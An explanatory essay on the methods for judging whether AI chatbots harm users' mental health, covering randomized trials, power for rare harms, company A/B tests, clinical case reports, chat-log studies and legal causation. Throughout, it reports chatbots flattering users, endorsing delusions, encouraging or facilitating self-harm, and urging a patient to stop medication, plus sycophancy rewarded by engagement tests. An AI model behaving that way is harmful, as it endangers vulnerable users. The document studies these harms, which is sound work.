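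Fang and colleagues also adjusted for people's loneliness at the start, which helps but doesn't solve the problem. A questionnaire measures loneliness imperfectly, and someone may become lonely in the second week and chat more as a result. If chatting for longer causes loneliness, time spent chatting is a mediator, so adjusting for it removes part of the voice's effect.

The claim that voice chatbots are good for people when used briefly but bad for them when used at length has the same weakness. It relies on comparing people who kept their conversations short with people who didn't, and conversation length wasn't randomly assigned.

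Randomization supports the revised results for the conditions. With about 327 people in each of the text and voice conditions, though, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more, so the results don't prove that the conditions are equally safe. The other revised finding, that heavier users fared worse, is no better protected from self-selection than the surveys of companionship users, even though it comes from a randomized trial. To find out whether longer use does harm, researchers would have to assign the amount of use, for example by limiting some people to five minutes a day and giving others a target of thirty.

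Zhao and colleagues have some indirect evidence, because they asked people how much they used AI each day before assigning them to give it up, so the assignment can't have affected the answers. If minutes of daily use make people lonely, loneliness should have fallen most among the heaviest users, but it fell no more for them than for anyone else. It did fall more among people with older ChatGPT accounts. This could mean that harm builds up over the years, or that people who signed up early differ from those who signed up later.

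Studies of *how* chatbots affect people run into the same difficulty. In the Replika trial, Guingrich and Graziano found that people with a stronger desire for company saw the chatbot as more humanlike, and that people who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships. They conclude that seeing the chatbot as humanlike mediates its effect on people's social lives. But the trial randomized only who got Replika, not how much participants wanted company or how humanlike they found the chatbot. A vivid imagination, for example, might lead someone both to see the chatbot as humanlike and to report large effects on her relationships. The measure of impact also ignores direction, since a participant who thought Replika had greatly helped her relationships got the same score as one who thought it had greatly harmed them.

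### Harms too rare for a trial

None of these trials could tell us whether chatbots cause psychosis or suicide. The number of people that researchers need in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm in the two groups. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. Because the denominator is squared, n grows quickly as the difference between the rates shrinks.

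OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If chatting doubled a rate of that size to 0.14%, a trial would need about 33,600 people per group to detect the difference, according to the formula. The French trial had about 6,200 per group, so its researchers could expect roughly four cases among the controls and nine in the chatting group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At a rate of 0.07%, researchers could expect fewer than one case among the 981 people in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

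The figure of 33,600 is also optimistic. It is based on the assumptions that everyone in one group chats and nobody in the other does, that the researchers recruit a cross-section of the population, and that they recognise every crisis without raising false alarms. The table shows what happens when these assumptions are relaxed one at a time, if chatting doubles the true risk.

| Assumption | Rates compared | People needed per group |
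|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 0.07% and 0.14% | 33,600 |
| Only 40% of the chatting group chat | 0.07% and 0.098% | 168,000 |
| The trial excludes the most vulnerable tenth of people, who have 80% of the crises | 0.016% and 0.031% | 151,000 |
| Six of every seven cases among the controls are false alarms | 0.07% and 0.08% | 1.2 million |

The last row uses the invented error rates from the first section. The true rate doubles from 0.01% to 0.02%, but false alarms nearly hide the difference because they add another 0.06 percentage points to the rate in both groups.

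The third row also matters because trials may leave out the people most at risk. Researchers can't ethically assign someone with a history of psychosis to months of talking with a flattering chatbot, and an ethics committee will usually expect them to exclude people whom the trial might harm. Even if nobody excludes them, such people may not take part. Fréget and colleagues planned to exclude only people who failed an attention check, but someone having a manic episode is unlikely to fill in one online questionnaire and then another four weeks later. If chatbots endanger mainly vulnerable people, as many clinicians suspect, a trial without them could miss the harm even if it had enough participants.

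Trials of therapy chatbots recruit people in distress. ReachMD describes one with 995 distressed university students, in which a conversational AI platform was associated with less anxiety after 12 weeks than in-person group therapy. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about what happens when someone with paranoid ideas talks to a companion app all night, because the platform was built for treatment and tested on people who had signed up for help.

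The other limit is time. Apart from the therapy trials, none of these trials asked people to chat for more than four weeks. The developer in the first section had used her chatbot for months before she was spending several hours a day on it, while participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged about five minutes a day. Participants in the Replika trial also started with a chatbot that had no history with them, and three weeks at ten minutes a day provides little conversation for a personalization feedback loop to build on. French participants could use their existing accounts, so some of them may have had years of stored memories, but nobody recorded who did.

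A trial large and long enough to detect rare harms would be hard for any university to run. It would need to follow at least 67,200 people, split into two equal groups, for a year or more. That size would be less of an obstacle for a company, since fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would be enough.

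## Randomizing the model version and its memory at sign-up

To find out whether the way a model responds causes harm, researchers have to give every participant a chatbot and randomly assign the version. Such a trial estimates Y(π) − Y(π′), the effect of one response policy instead of another.

### Five degrees of friendliness

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults and gave each person one of five versions of the same model for four weeks. The versions differed in *relationship-seeking*, which includes joking, simulating emotion, claiming to have lived through things and showing interest in the user. The researchers created them with a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations as it wrote. Adding the whole vector (+1)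 gave the friendliest version and subtracting it (−1) gave the coldest. The other three versions used +0.5, 0 and −0.5.

A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but users can override it during a conversation, which would let participants choose their own exposure again. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25.

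The study also randomized the conversation topic and whether the model had memory. Half the participants discussed emotional and personal matters, and the other half debated British policy. Separately, for half of all participants, the model received summaries of earlier conversations and an instruction to use them. For the rest, every conversation started afresh. Everyone chatted for five to ten minutes each weekday.

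The main comparison was between the two friendly versions and the two cold ones. Each week, participants rated from 0 to 100 how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. This *separation distress* was 6.04 points higher with the friendly versions. Participants also felt better understood by the friendly versions (+10.34 points) and relied on them a little more (+2.71). As the novelty wore off, the friendly versions' lead in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

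| Outcome | Friendly versions, compared with cold | Memory, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was (0–100) | +7.40 | No significant difference |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 | No significant difference |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04, not significant | No significant difference |
| Model seen as a friend more than a tool (0–100) | +14.48 | +2.98 |
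| How conscious AI seems (0–100) | +11.01 | +4.53 |

Emotional health here combines depression, anxiety and general well-being, and social health combines loneliness and contact with other people. The margin of error for emotional health was 0.05 standard deviations either way, so friendliness probably had at most a tiny average effect on it within a month. The chatbots could still have helped or harmed people if the friendly and cold versions did so equally. The topic did make a small difference. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics.

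Kirk and colleagues also looked for a pattern they call dependency, in which a person's separation distress rises over the month while their enjoyment falls. It appeared in 23% of participants. They estimate that one more person shows it for every 23 people who get a friendly version instead of a cold one, a difference of 4.3 percentage points (roughly 25% against 21%). When they compared friendly versions discussing emotions with cold versions discussing politics, the estimate was one more person for every 11.

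The "dependency" classification uses only the direction of two trends in people's ratings, so it is not a diagnosis. Any fall in enjoyment counts toward it, and enjoyment of the friendly versions had more room to fall because it started higher. Some of the additional cases may therefore be people who got used to a charming chatbot. The statistical test also checked only for an increase, which makes a significant result easier to get.

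Participants noticed the memory. When asked whether the model seemed to remember earlier conversations, those with memory averaged 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the others. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) also found that memory had little effect on how people felt. They had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days, and closeness to the chatbot grew at about the same rate whether it had memory, a profile from a questionnaire, or neither. The clearest sign of a personalization feedback loop was that the amount people revealed about themselves in the conversations grew faster with memory.

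These results are much less alarming than those of the tests in which memory made models more sycophantic. But those tests used questions designed to get the model to agree with a mistake, and questions like these are rare in most people's conversations.

### What a month of short chats leaves out

Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes add up to less than three and a half hours over the month. Participants came from the general population, so the trial included few of the people clinicians worry about most and was far too small to detect rare harms among them. Kirk and colleagues cite reports of crises among vulnerable users as evidence that explicit harm is possible.

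The model was Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model (anyone can download it) from 2024. Steering requires access to a model's internal calculations, which companies don't give outsiders for their leading models. Newer models may hold longer and more persuasive conversations. The choice was still realistic in that Meta used the same model to build the characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, according to *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026).

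A more basic problem is that steering changed several traits at once. On tests of sycophancy, the model's average score rose from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. So we can attribute the extra separation distress to the friendly versions, but we can't tell from the trial whether warmth or sycophancy produced it.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, better isolated the effect of agreement. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. The three chatbots had identical instructions about tone and differed only in how they responded to users' views. People with the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared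 with 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. The researchers had listed this satisfaction outcome as exploratory in advance, so the result needs replicating, but it is evidence about the effect of a chatbot's disposition and not just of having a chatbot. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations, so the study did not measure any effect memory might add.

### Assigning versions to new users

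In *randomized onboarding*, a company assigns each new user at random to a model version or memory setting and keeps them on it. These users have come for their own reasons, unlike volunteers whom researchers pay to chat, and some of them are lonely and awake at 2 a.m. The estimand is

effect = average of Y(π₁) − Y(π₀) among people who sign up

where π₁ and π₀ are the two response policies. A vulnerable person is as likely to get one as the other, so the problem of the two equally dangerous products disappears, even if nobody has recorded who was vulnerable.

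Randomization also removes the need to untangle the feedback loop, because the loop is now part of the treatment. Suppose π₁ encourages a man to confide in it, he then chats for longer, and its memory stores more of his suspicions. All of this follows from the version he got, so it is part of the effect of π₁.

New users are better subjects than existing users, who may already be attached to the old version and suffer when it changes. But the result applies only to the kind of people who sign up, and it would change if more vulnerable people joined.

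Random assignment also doesn't control who keeps using the app. Suppose a company gives a warm version to 10,000 new users and a plain one to another 10,000, and that 1,000 in each group are vulnerable. With either version, 4% of vulnerable users and 0.5% of the others come to harm. After six months, half of the others are still using the app in both groups, but 80% of vulnerable users remain in the warm group and 40% in the plain group. If the company counts harm only among people who are still active, it will find rates of 1.03% for the warm version and 0.79% for the plain one, although the two versions are equally dangerous. To avoid this error, it has to follow up everyone it assigned, including people who have deleted the app, so it needs their agreement to later surveys or to the use of their medical records.

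Some people who leave the plain version will download a warmer rival, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups as originally assigned. That smaller difference may still be the right one for the company's decision, because users would also leave for the rival if the company made the plain version standard.

### Opening the loop

Randomly assigning new users to model versions can show that a version harms people, but not how much of the harm depends on the model adapting to them. To measure the part that depends on memory, a company can randomize version and memory separately, as Kirk and colleagues did. The harm rates here are invented.

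| | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic version | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Plain version | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Effect of sycophancy | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

Memory adds 0.5 points to the effect of sycophancy. The remaining 0.3 points could still involve a loop, because the model can adapt within a single conversation.

"Memory" needs a precise definition. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, people in the memory group were less willing to take the chatbot's advice after the first session, when it had nothing to remember. The researchers suggest that the instructions to personalize, which the control version lacked, may explain this. A third group with the instructions but no memories would separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of memory. People may also stop using a chatbot that forgets. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, users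 in both groups wanted it to remember more of their past conversations.

Switching memory off removes information as well as adaptation. A *yoked control* keeps the amount of adaptation the same and removes only its fit to the person. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement*, a study of game-based learning, describes the method. Researchers pair participants and randomly assign one of each pair to get help that responds to her needs. Her partner gets the same help, whether he needs it or not.

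A chatbot could apply one user's adjustments to another user. It couldn't reuse the replies themselves, because they would make no sense in a different conversation. Suppose a system raises or lowers its level of agreement each day according to how a woman has responded. The chatbot of a man paired with her would use the same levels on the same days while answering what he wrote. Both would get the same total amount of agreement, so a difference in harm would come from matching it to the person. If his moods happened to follow hers, the levels would suit him too, and the comparison would understate the effect of matching. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did something similar when they gave models the profile, or a long earlier conversation, of a different invented person. Swapping real users' memories would be a poor way to do this, because it would expose their secrets and confuse users whose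 chatbot mentioned details of a stranger's life.

Researchers can also randomize the same person many times. In a *micro-randomized trial*, each time a user voices a suspicion, the system might randomly either question it gently or only acknowledge how she feels. It could later ask how she slept, or whether she called a friend the next day. Because the researchers set the odds, every kind of user has a known, nonzero chance of getting each reply, which restores the positivity that ordinary chat logs may lack.

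Developers already use parts of this design. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) explains that most experiments on the tutoring chatbot Khanmigo assign versions by conversation, so a student may get version A in one chat and version B in the next. Nie and colleagues report that when Meta compares two models before release, both models reply at every turn and an annotator picks the better reply. The conversation then continues from one of the two replies, chosen at random, so that the history doesn't favour either model.

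If the companion remembers past conversations, though, version B's memory on Tuesday will include what version A encouraged on Monday. Researchers can still estimate how Monday's assignment affects Friday's mood, averaged over the random assignments in between. But nobody in such a trial gets months of uninterrupted flattery, so harms that require it won't appear.

The next design uses the randomness already in a chatbot's replies. A company could take a moment from its logs when a user voiced a delusion and run the same model on the same history 100 times. If 30 of the replies endorse the delusion, that user had about a 30% chance of an endorsement. Researchers could repeat this for thousands of such moments and compare people who happened to get endorsements with people who didn't, weighting them as in a marginal structural model. No hidden vulnerability can distort the comparison, because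 chance alone determines which of the possible replies to a given history the user gets.

This method exposes nobody to anything new, which makes it attractive for studying delusions. But it requires the company to have kept the exact model, instructions and settings. It also fails when the model would almost always say the same thing. It measures the effect of one reply and whatever followed from it, and that effect may be small.

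### Randomizing some people and letting others choose

A *preference trial* measures self-selection, whereas these other designs prevent it or work around it. The company divides new users at random into two groups, then assigns versions at random in one group and lets people choose in the other. Suppose half of those who can choose pick the warm version, and the harm rates are as follows.

| | Warm version | Plain version |
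|---|---|---|
| Assigned at random | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Chosen by the user | 3.0% | 1.0% |

The warm version raises risk by 0.4 points on average, but among people who chose their version, risk is 2.0 points higher with the warm one. We can work out why from the second row, which shows that people who would choose the warm version have a 3.0% risk with it. They make up half of those assigned the warm version, so for the whole group to average 2.1%, the other half must have a 1.2% risk. By the same reasoning, people who would choose the warm version have a 2.4% risk if they get the plain one. The warm version therefore adds 0.6 points to the risk of people who would choose it and 0.2 points to the risk of everyone else.

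This also splits the 2.0-point gap into an effect of 0.6 points and a difference of 1.4 points between the two kinds of people. These are the two brackets from the first section. A preference trial also measures the effect on the keenest users, whom the phone company's lottery missed, provided that a version harms a person equally whether or not she chose it.

People do prefer some chatbots to others. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people talked briefly to all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

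*Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) used a related design to test how well statistical adjustment corrects for such choices. In four Twitter experiments, each with millions of users, the treatment group got a feature such as personalized notifications by default but could opt out, and 1% to 10% did. The control group never got the feature. Random assignment gave the true effect on those who kept it. The researchers then ignored the control group and compared people who kept the feature with people who opted out, as an outside observer might have to. In three of the four experiments, this comparison got the direction of the effect wrong, even after matching, regression or weighting.

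Milli and colleagues call the underlying difficulty a Catch-22. Platforms give users choices partly because nobody has a good model of what each user wants, but researchers need such a model to adjust for those choices. The outcomes in these experiments were unrelated to mental health, but people's reasons for picking a companion chatbot seem, if anything, harder to record than their reasons for turning off notifications.

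### The experiments that companies already run

Chatbot companies routinely run *A/B tests*, in which they give different versions to randomly chosen users and compare the results. Nie and colleagues describe tests of eight new models for Meta's characters. Each version typically went to 10% of users, and the company measured the results for a week. Seven of the eight models increased engagement, and one of those raised a measure of engagement depth by 19.4%. That measure averages only over people who engaged with the characters, so it has the same weakness as counting harm only among active users. If a version led many more people to try one brief chat, the average could fall without anyone becoming less engaged.

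OpenAI ran such a test before releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies, and how they used ChatGPT. These measures favoured the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update based on the user results. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the winning version was called "HH" internally and that users returned to it more often. The team in charge of the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic.

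The problem was what OpenAI measured; nothing suggests that the random assignment went wrong. A man who is becoming deluded may return more often and rate the replies more highly, and the test then counts his illness as a success. OpenAI concedes that its tests "didn't have the right signals". In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that routine testing of this kind can push models toward keeping users, even if no engineer intends it.

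The update also combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Detecting such an effect requires testing the changes in combination, as in the table of version and memory above, rather than one at a time. OpenAI also reported that memory had worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

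Outsiders can't check any of this. OpenAI's account gives no figures for the test, not even the number of participants, and the public knows about HH only because journalists investigated. A company can also be slow to act on its own evidence. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after the trial with MIT, OpenAI's safety researchers wanted to nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed for months.

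Records of old A/B tests could still be useful because they show which users were randomly given which version. OpenAI already has software that detects signs of psychosis and suicidal planning in conversations, so the company, or a regulator with access to its data, could compare how often those signs appeared in each group. The comparison would cover only the days of the test, since everyone gets the winning version afterwards. It would also need an outcome measured outside the chat, because people may disclose suicidal thoughts more often to a warmer model even if it doesn't cause any.

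### Is it ethical to assign a version suspected of harm?

The obvious objection to these trials is that they might deliberately expose people to something dangerous. One answer is to compare the current product with a version meant to be safer. If that version really is safer, nobody in the trial is worse off than they would have been without the trial. But if the company already believes the new version is safer, it has a reason to give it to everybody at once.

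A staggered release partly solves this problem. OpenAI took about a day to give its April update to all users. If a company instead released a safety improvement to randomly chosen groups over three months, everyone would have it by the end of that period, and the users still waiting would serve as a comparison group. This is easiest to justify when experts disagree about which version is better, as they do about some replies to delusions, where a blunt challenge may backfire. It is much harder to justify for a version that encourages suicidal plans, which no company should need a trial to remove.

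Defenders of such trials can also point out that companies already assign versions at random to increase engagement, so measuring harm as well would add protection without adding risk. This is a good argument for measuring harm in tests that would happen anyway, but it doesn't excuse the lack of consent, which critics of online experiments have long objected to. Milli and colleagues trace much of the criticism to a Facebook study that changed the emotional tone of people's news feeds to see whether this affected their moods.

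Asking for consent can bias a study, because people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. Telling them that their chatbot might flatter them could also change how they respond to flattery. A company could ask new users at sign-up whether they agree to receive one of several versions at random, without describing the differences, and explain everything at the end. Akbulut and colleagues told participants afterwards which version they had used and let them have their data deleted. OpenAI's plan for an "alpha" phase, in which users volunteer to test new models, provides consent but doesn't remove self-selection unless OpenAI also assigns the volunteers to models at random. Some of those at greatest risk, such as children or people in the middle of a psychotic episode, can't give valid consent.

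Safeguards can weaken the exposure that a trial is meant to study. In a pilot, Akbulut and colleagues noticed their model making some conversations more emotional, so they told every version to avoid doing so. Kirk and colleagues gave participants educational material each week and a button for reporting harm, which participants used only to report technical faults. These precautions were sensible, but they mean that the trials tested chatbots that were better supervised than the ones most people use.

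Ending a trial can itself cause distress. Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a last conversation, and 44% said goodbye. Separation distress had risen in the final week. The loss could be much worse after a year, so a company should let people keep their version or move away from it gradually.

A longer trial also needs a rule for stopping early and an independent committee to apply it. If the committee stopped the first time the groups differed significantly, repeated checks would make a false alarm more likely. With five checks, each with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the overall risk is about 14% when the versions are equally safe. Committees therefore set a stricter threshold for the early checks, though they may accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit.

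If a user describes a plan to kill herself, the system should move her to the safest version and offer her help at once, without waiting for the committee, whichever group she is in. Researchers should still count her in her original group and record the switch and offer of help as an outcome. Otherwise, a version that makes many users suicidal could look as safe as one that doesn't.

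## Case reports, transcripts and lawsuits: causation in one person

Even a perfect randomized trial measures only an average effect. If 2.0% of people with a sycophantic version of a chatbot came to harm, compared with 1.2% of people with a plain one, nobody could tell which of the harmed people would have been safe with the plain version. But a doctor treating a patient, or a court hearing a bereaved family's lawsuit, has to ask whether the chatbot harmed one particular person.

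### Patients in hospital records

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the few clinical counts with a denominator. The researchers searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for mentions of AI between December 2022 and April 2026, then read the notes of those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Of the 73 patients who remained, 28 had used a chatbot in a way that seemed to worsen their psychosis, 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot harmlessly, for example to find recipes.

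Of the 28 patients whose psychosis seemed to worsen, 17 (61%) were having their first psychotic episode. The share was much lower among patients with harmless use (3 of 17) and among those with delusions about AI (8 of 28). But 25 of the 28 patients whose psychosis seemed to worsen had taken psychiatric medication before, and 16 had already spent time in a psychiatric hospital, so the 61% figure doesn't show that chatbots made those patients ill. The researchers judged that the chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18.

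The 61% may also reflect which patients doctors ask about chatbots. A doctor seeing a patient in a first episode wants to know what has changed recently, but one who has treated a man's schizophrenia for ten years already has an explanation for his relapse and may never ask. First episodes would then be over-represented even if chatbots affected both kinds of patient equally. The 28 cases also cannot be evidence that chatbots worsen psychosis, because the researchers counted a patient only if the notes suggested that a chatbot had done so.

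The 28 patients make up 0.013% of everyone in the records. Bergson and colleagues say this converges with OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%, but their figure covers patients over more than three years, whether or not they used chatbots, while OpenAI's covers users in a single week. They also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but more than half the study period fell after that date, and chatbots were becoming more popular throughout.

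Danish researchers found 38 patients in a similar search of psychiatric records. According to PsyPost, doctors there don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the researchers think they found only a small fraction of the cases. They also accept that the patients might have worsened anyway.

Adding up published cases doesn't solve these problems. The 35 "cases" in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) are 35 publications, including a survey of 1,004 students, an opinion article and a review of 36 media stories. The same person could appear in several of them.

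A single case can be more informative if the person stops using the chatbot and then starts again. Doctors who suspect a drug reaction check whether the symptoms fade when the patient stops taking the drug and return when she resumes it. The woman described earlier who believed she could communicate with her dead brother relapsed while using a chatbot, but she had also stopped her medication. Abesadze and colleagues also describe a 19-year-old man with psychosis whose chatbot told him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him not to take his tablets. He improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, but they also addressed his chatbot use and helped him to see more people, so we can't separate the effects of these changes. Still, this is one of the more convincing cases, because doctors already know that stopping medication can cause a relapse in people with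 psychosis.

Other cases have an obvious explanation besides the chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Shah and Morrin attribute his manic psychosis to a drug. The chatbot may have made the episode longer or more severe without causing it.

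### What a transcript can settle

Transcripts provide much more detail than a doctor's notes. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people. (Mehta and colleagues' study of the belief loop used nearly the same messages.) Some of the 19 answered a survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them. Others came through The Human Line Project or journalists who had covered their stories. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions.

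More than 70% of the chatbots' messages flattered or affirmed these users. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested sources of help after 56% of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 10%. The replies that encouraged or facilitated self-harm were failures, whatever effect they had.

But everyone in the sample had delusions, so the study can't show how these users differed from people who stayed well. To find out, researchers would need logs from similar people who chatted as much without becoming deluded. If chatbots flattered those people just as often, flattery alone couldn't explain who fell ill.

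A transcript is good evidence of the order of events. It can show who first raised an idea, how the chatbot responded, and whether its replies changed over time. Mehta and colleagues found that chatbots tend to keep endorsing a delusion once they have started, so a user might mention an idea once and find the chatbot still developing it many messages later.

Who first raised the idea varies from case to case. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), the original report on the woman who had lost her brother, describes her pressing ChatGPT to "unlock" information about him and to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT at first warned her that it could never replace him. A Lebanese father who is suing OpenAI over the suicide of his 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib, alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark existential ideas unprompted. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins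 San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports the father's statement that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. Anyone with the logs can check both the count and whether the chatbot raised these ideas first.

Knowing whether the user or the chatbot introduced an idea does not settle causation. A chatbot can cause harm by endorsing a user's idea. An idea the chatbot introduced may have no effect, or may be one the user would soon have read in a book anyway.

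Transcripts are also poor evidence of a person's mental state. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) point out that two people can write similar things in very different states, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. They recommend linking donated transcripts to medical records, which would at least show whether a user was sleeping, taking medication or already under a doctor's care.

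A transcript can't show how the user's year would have gone otherwise. With the company's cooperation, an expert could feed the user's history up to a certain evening into a safer version of the model and see how it replies. If the reply is the same, the difference in design didn't matter at that point. If the reply is different, we still don't know what the user would have done next, because the expert can rerun only the model.

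### The doubling-of-risk rule

Courts have faced this problem before with drugs and chemicals, and some have turned to statistics. The *relative risk*, RR, is the risk of harm with an exposure divided by the risk without it. The *excess fraction* is the attributable fraction described earlier, calculated from the relative risk:

excess fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

| Relative risk | Cases per 100,000 exposed people, if 100 would occur anyway | Excess cases | Excess fraction |
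|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 120 | 20 | 17% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 5 | 500 | 400 | 80% |

In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Some American courts have interpreted this as a probability above 50%, and therefore a relative risk above 2. The best-known example is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, in which families blamed a morning sickness drug for their children's birth defects. In 1995, a federal appeals court applying California law required them to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk.

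The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the 1980s that this rule rests on a mistake. The probability of causation is the etiologic fraction (the share of cases that the exposure actually produced), which can be higher than the excess fraction. At a relative risk of 1.2, 120 people come to harm instead of 100, and this could happen in several ways:

- The chatbot harms 20 people, and the other 100 would have come to the same harm on the same day. It caused 17% of the cases.
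- The chatbot harms 80 people and protects 60 others who would have come to harm without it. It caused 80 of the 120 cases, or 67%.
- The chatbot harms 20 people and makes the other 100 fall ill months earlier than they would have. It played a part in all 120 cases.

The totals for the year are the same each time, so a court can't tell from them which of these happened. The doubling rule would reject all 120 claims in every case.

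Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000) how much such data can establish. They define the *probability of necessity*, PN, as the probability that someone who had the exposure and came to harm would have escaped it without the exposure. Let p₁ be the risk with the exposure and p₀ the risk without it. If there is no confounding and the exposure raises the risk, then

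(RR − 1) / RR ≤ PN ≤ (1 − p₀) / p₁

For rare harms, the upper limit on the probability of causation is always 100%. A relative risk of 1.2 therefore puts the probability between 17% and 100%, and a relative risk of 2 puts it between 50% and 100%. The lower limit, the excess fraction, is the exact probability only if the exposure never protects anyone, which is doubtful for a product that many people find comforting. So a court can reasonably accept a relative risk above 2 as proof of causation, but it shouldn't treat a lower one as disproof.

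PN excludes cases that would have occurred later in the same year without the exposure, but Greenland and Robins include them. Excluding them would be strange for deaths, since causing a death always means making it happen earlier.

This reasoning holds only if the relative risk is free of confounding. In the earlier example of two equally dangerous products, A's harm rate was 2.8 times B's only because more of A's users were vulnerable. That ratio would give an excess fraction of 64% and bounds of 64% and 100%. A court that trusted these figures would hold A's maker liable to every harmed user, although replacing A with B would not have reduced the number of cases.

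Tian and Pearl provide a correction for cases where a trial has shown how many people would come to harm if everyone used product B:

PN ≥ (all harmed users − harmed users if everyone used B) / harmed users of A

A and B together have 2,575 harmed users, and the total would be the same if everyone used B, so the lower bound is zero. The upper bound is still 100%, because some people harmed while using A could have been fine with B, and others who were fine with A could have been harmed with B. The data therefore can't show whether A harmed any particular person, and they looked decisive only because of confounding.

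### Taking the victim as found

Most courts ask whether the harm would have happened *but for* the defendant's conduct, which is a question about one person's missing potential outcome. In California, jurors decide whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, and conduct usually doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. A law firm's page, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen's ChatGPT Use*, identifies this as a central question in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the best-known case against OpenAI.

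The but-for test doesn't require the defendant's conduct to be the only cause, or even the main one. If a man's illness required both his vulnerability and the chatbot's replies, the replies are a but-for cause.

Once a plaintiff has proved causation, the defendant has to *take the victim as found*. In *Vosburg v. Putney*, an 1891 Wisconsin case, a schoolboy lightly kicked a classmate whose leg had an earlier injury, and the classmate lost the use of the leg. The kicker was liable for the whole injury, although the kick would hardly have hurt anyone else. The rule can also cover mental illness. *Steinhauser v. Hertz* (1970) concerned a 14-year-old girl who developed schizophrenia after a car crash that left her physically unhurt. The appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury should have been able to consider whether the crash had set off an illness she was already disposed to.

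Statisticians try to remove the influence of vulnerability from a comparison because it can make a harmless product look dangerous. Under the rule in *Vosburg*, a defendant is liable for all the harm it caused, even if the plaintiff's vulnerability made that harm worse. The two approaches are compatible because the rule applies only after the plaintiff has established causation. A company isn't liable for a psychosis that would have occurred anyway. If its chatbot made an existing illness worse, the company is generally liable only for the worsening. The court in *Steinhauser* also said that damages should reflect the chance that the girl would have developed schizophrenia without the crash.

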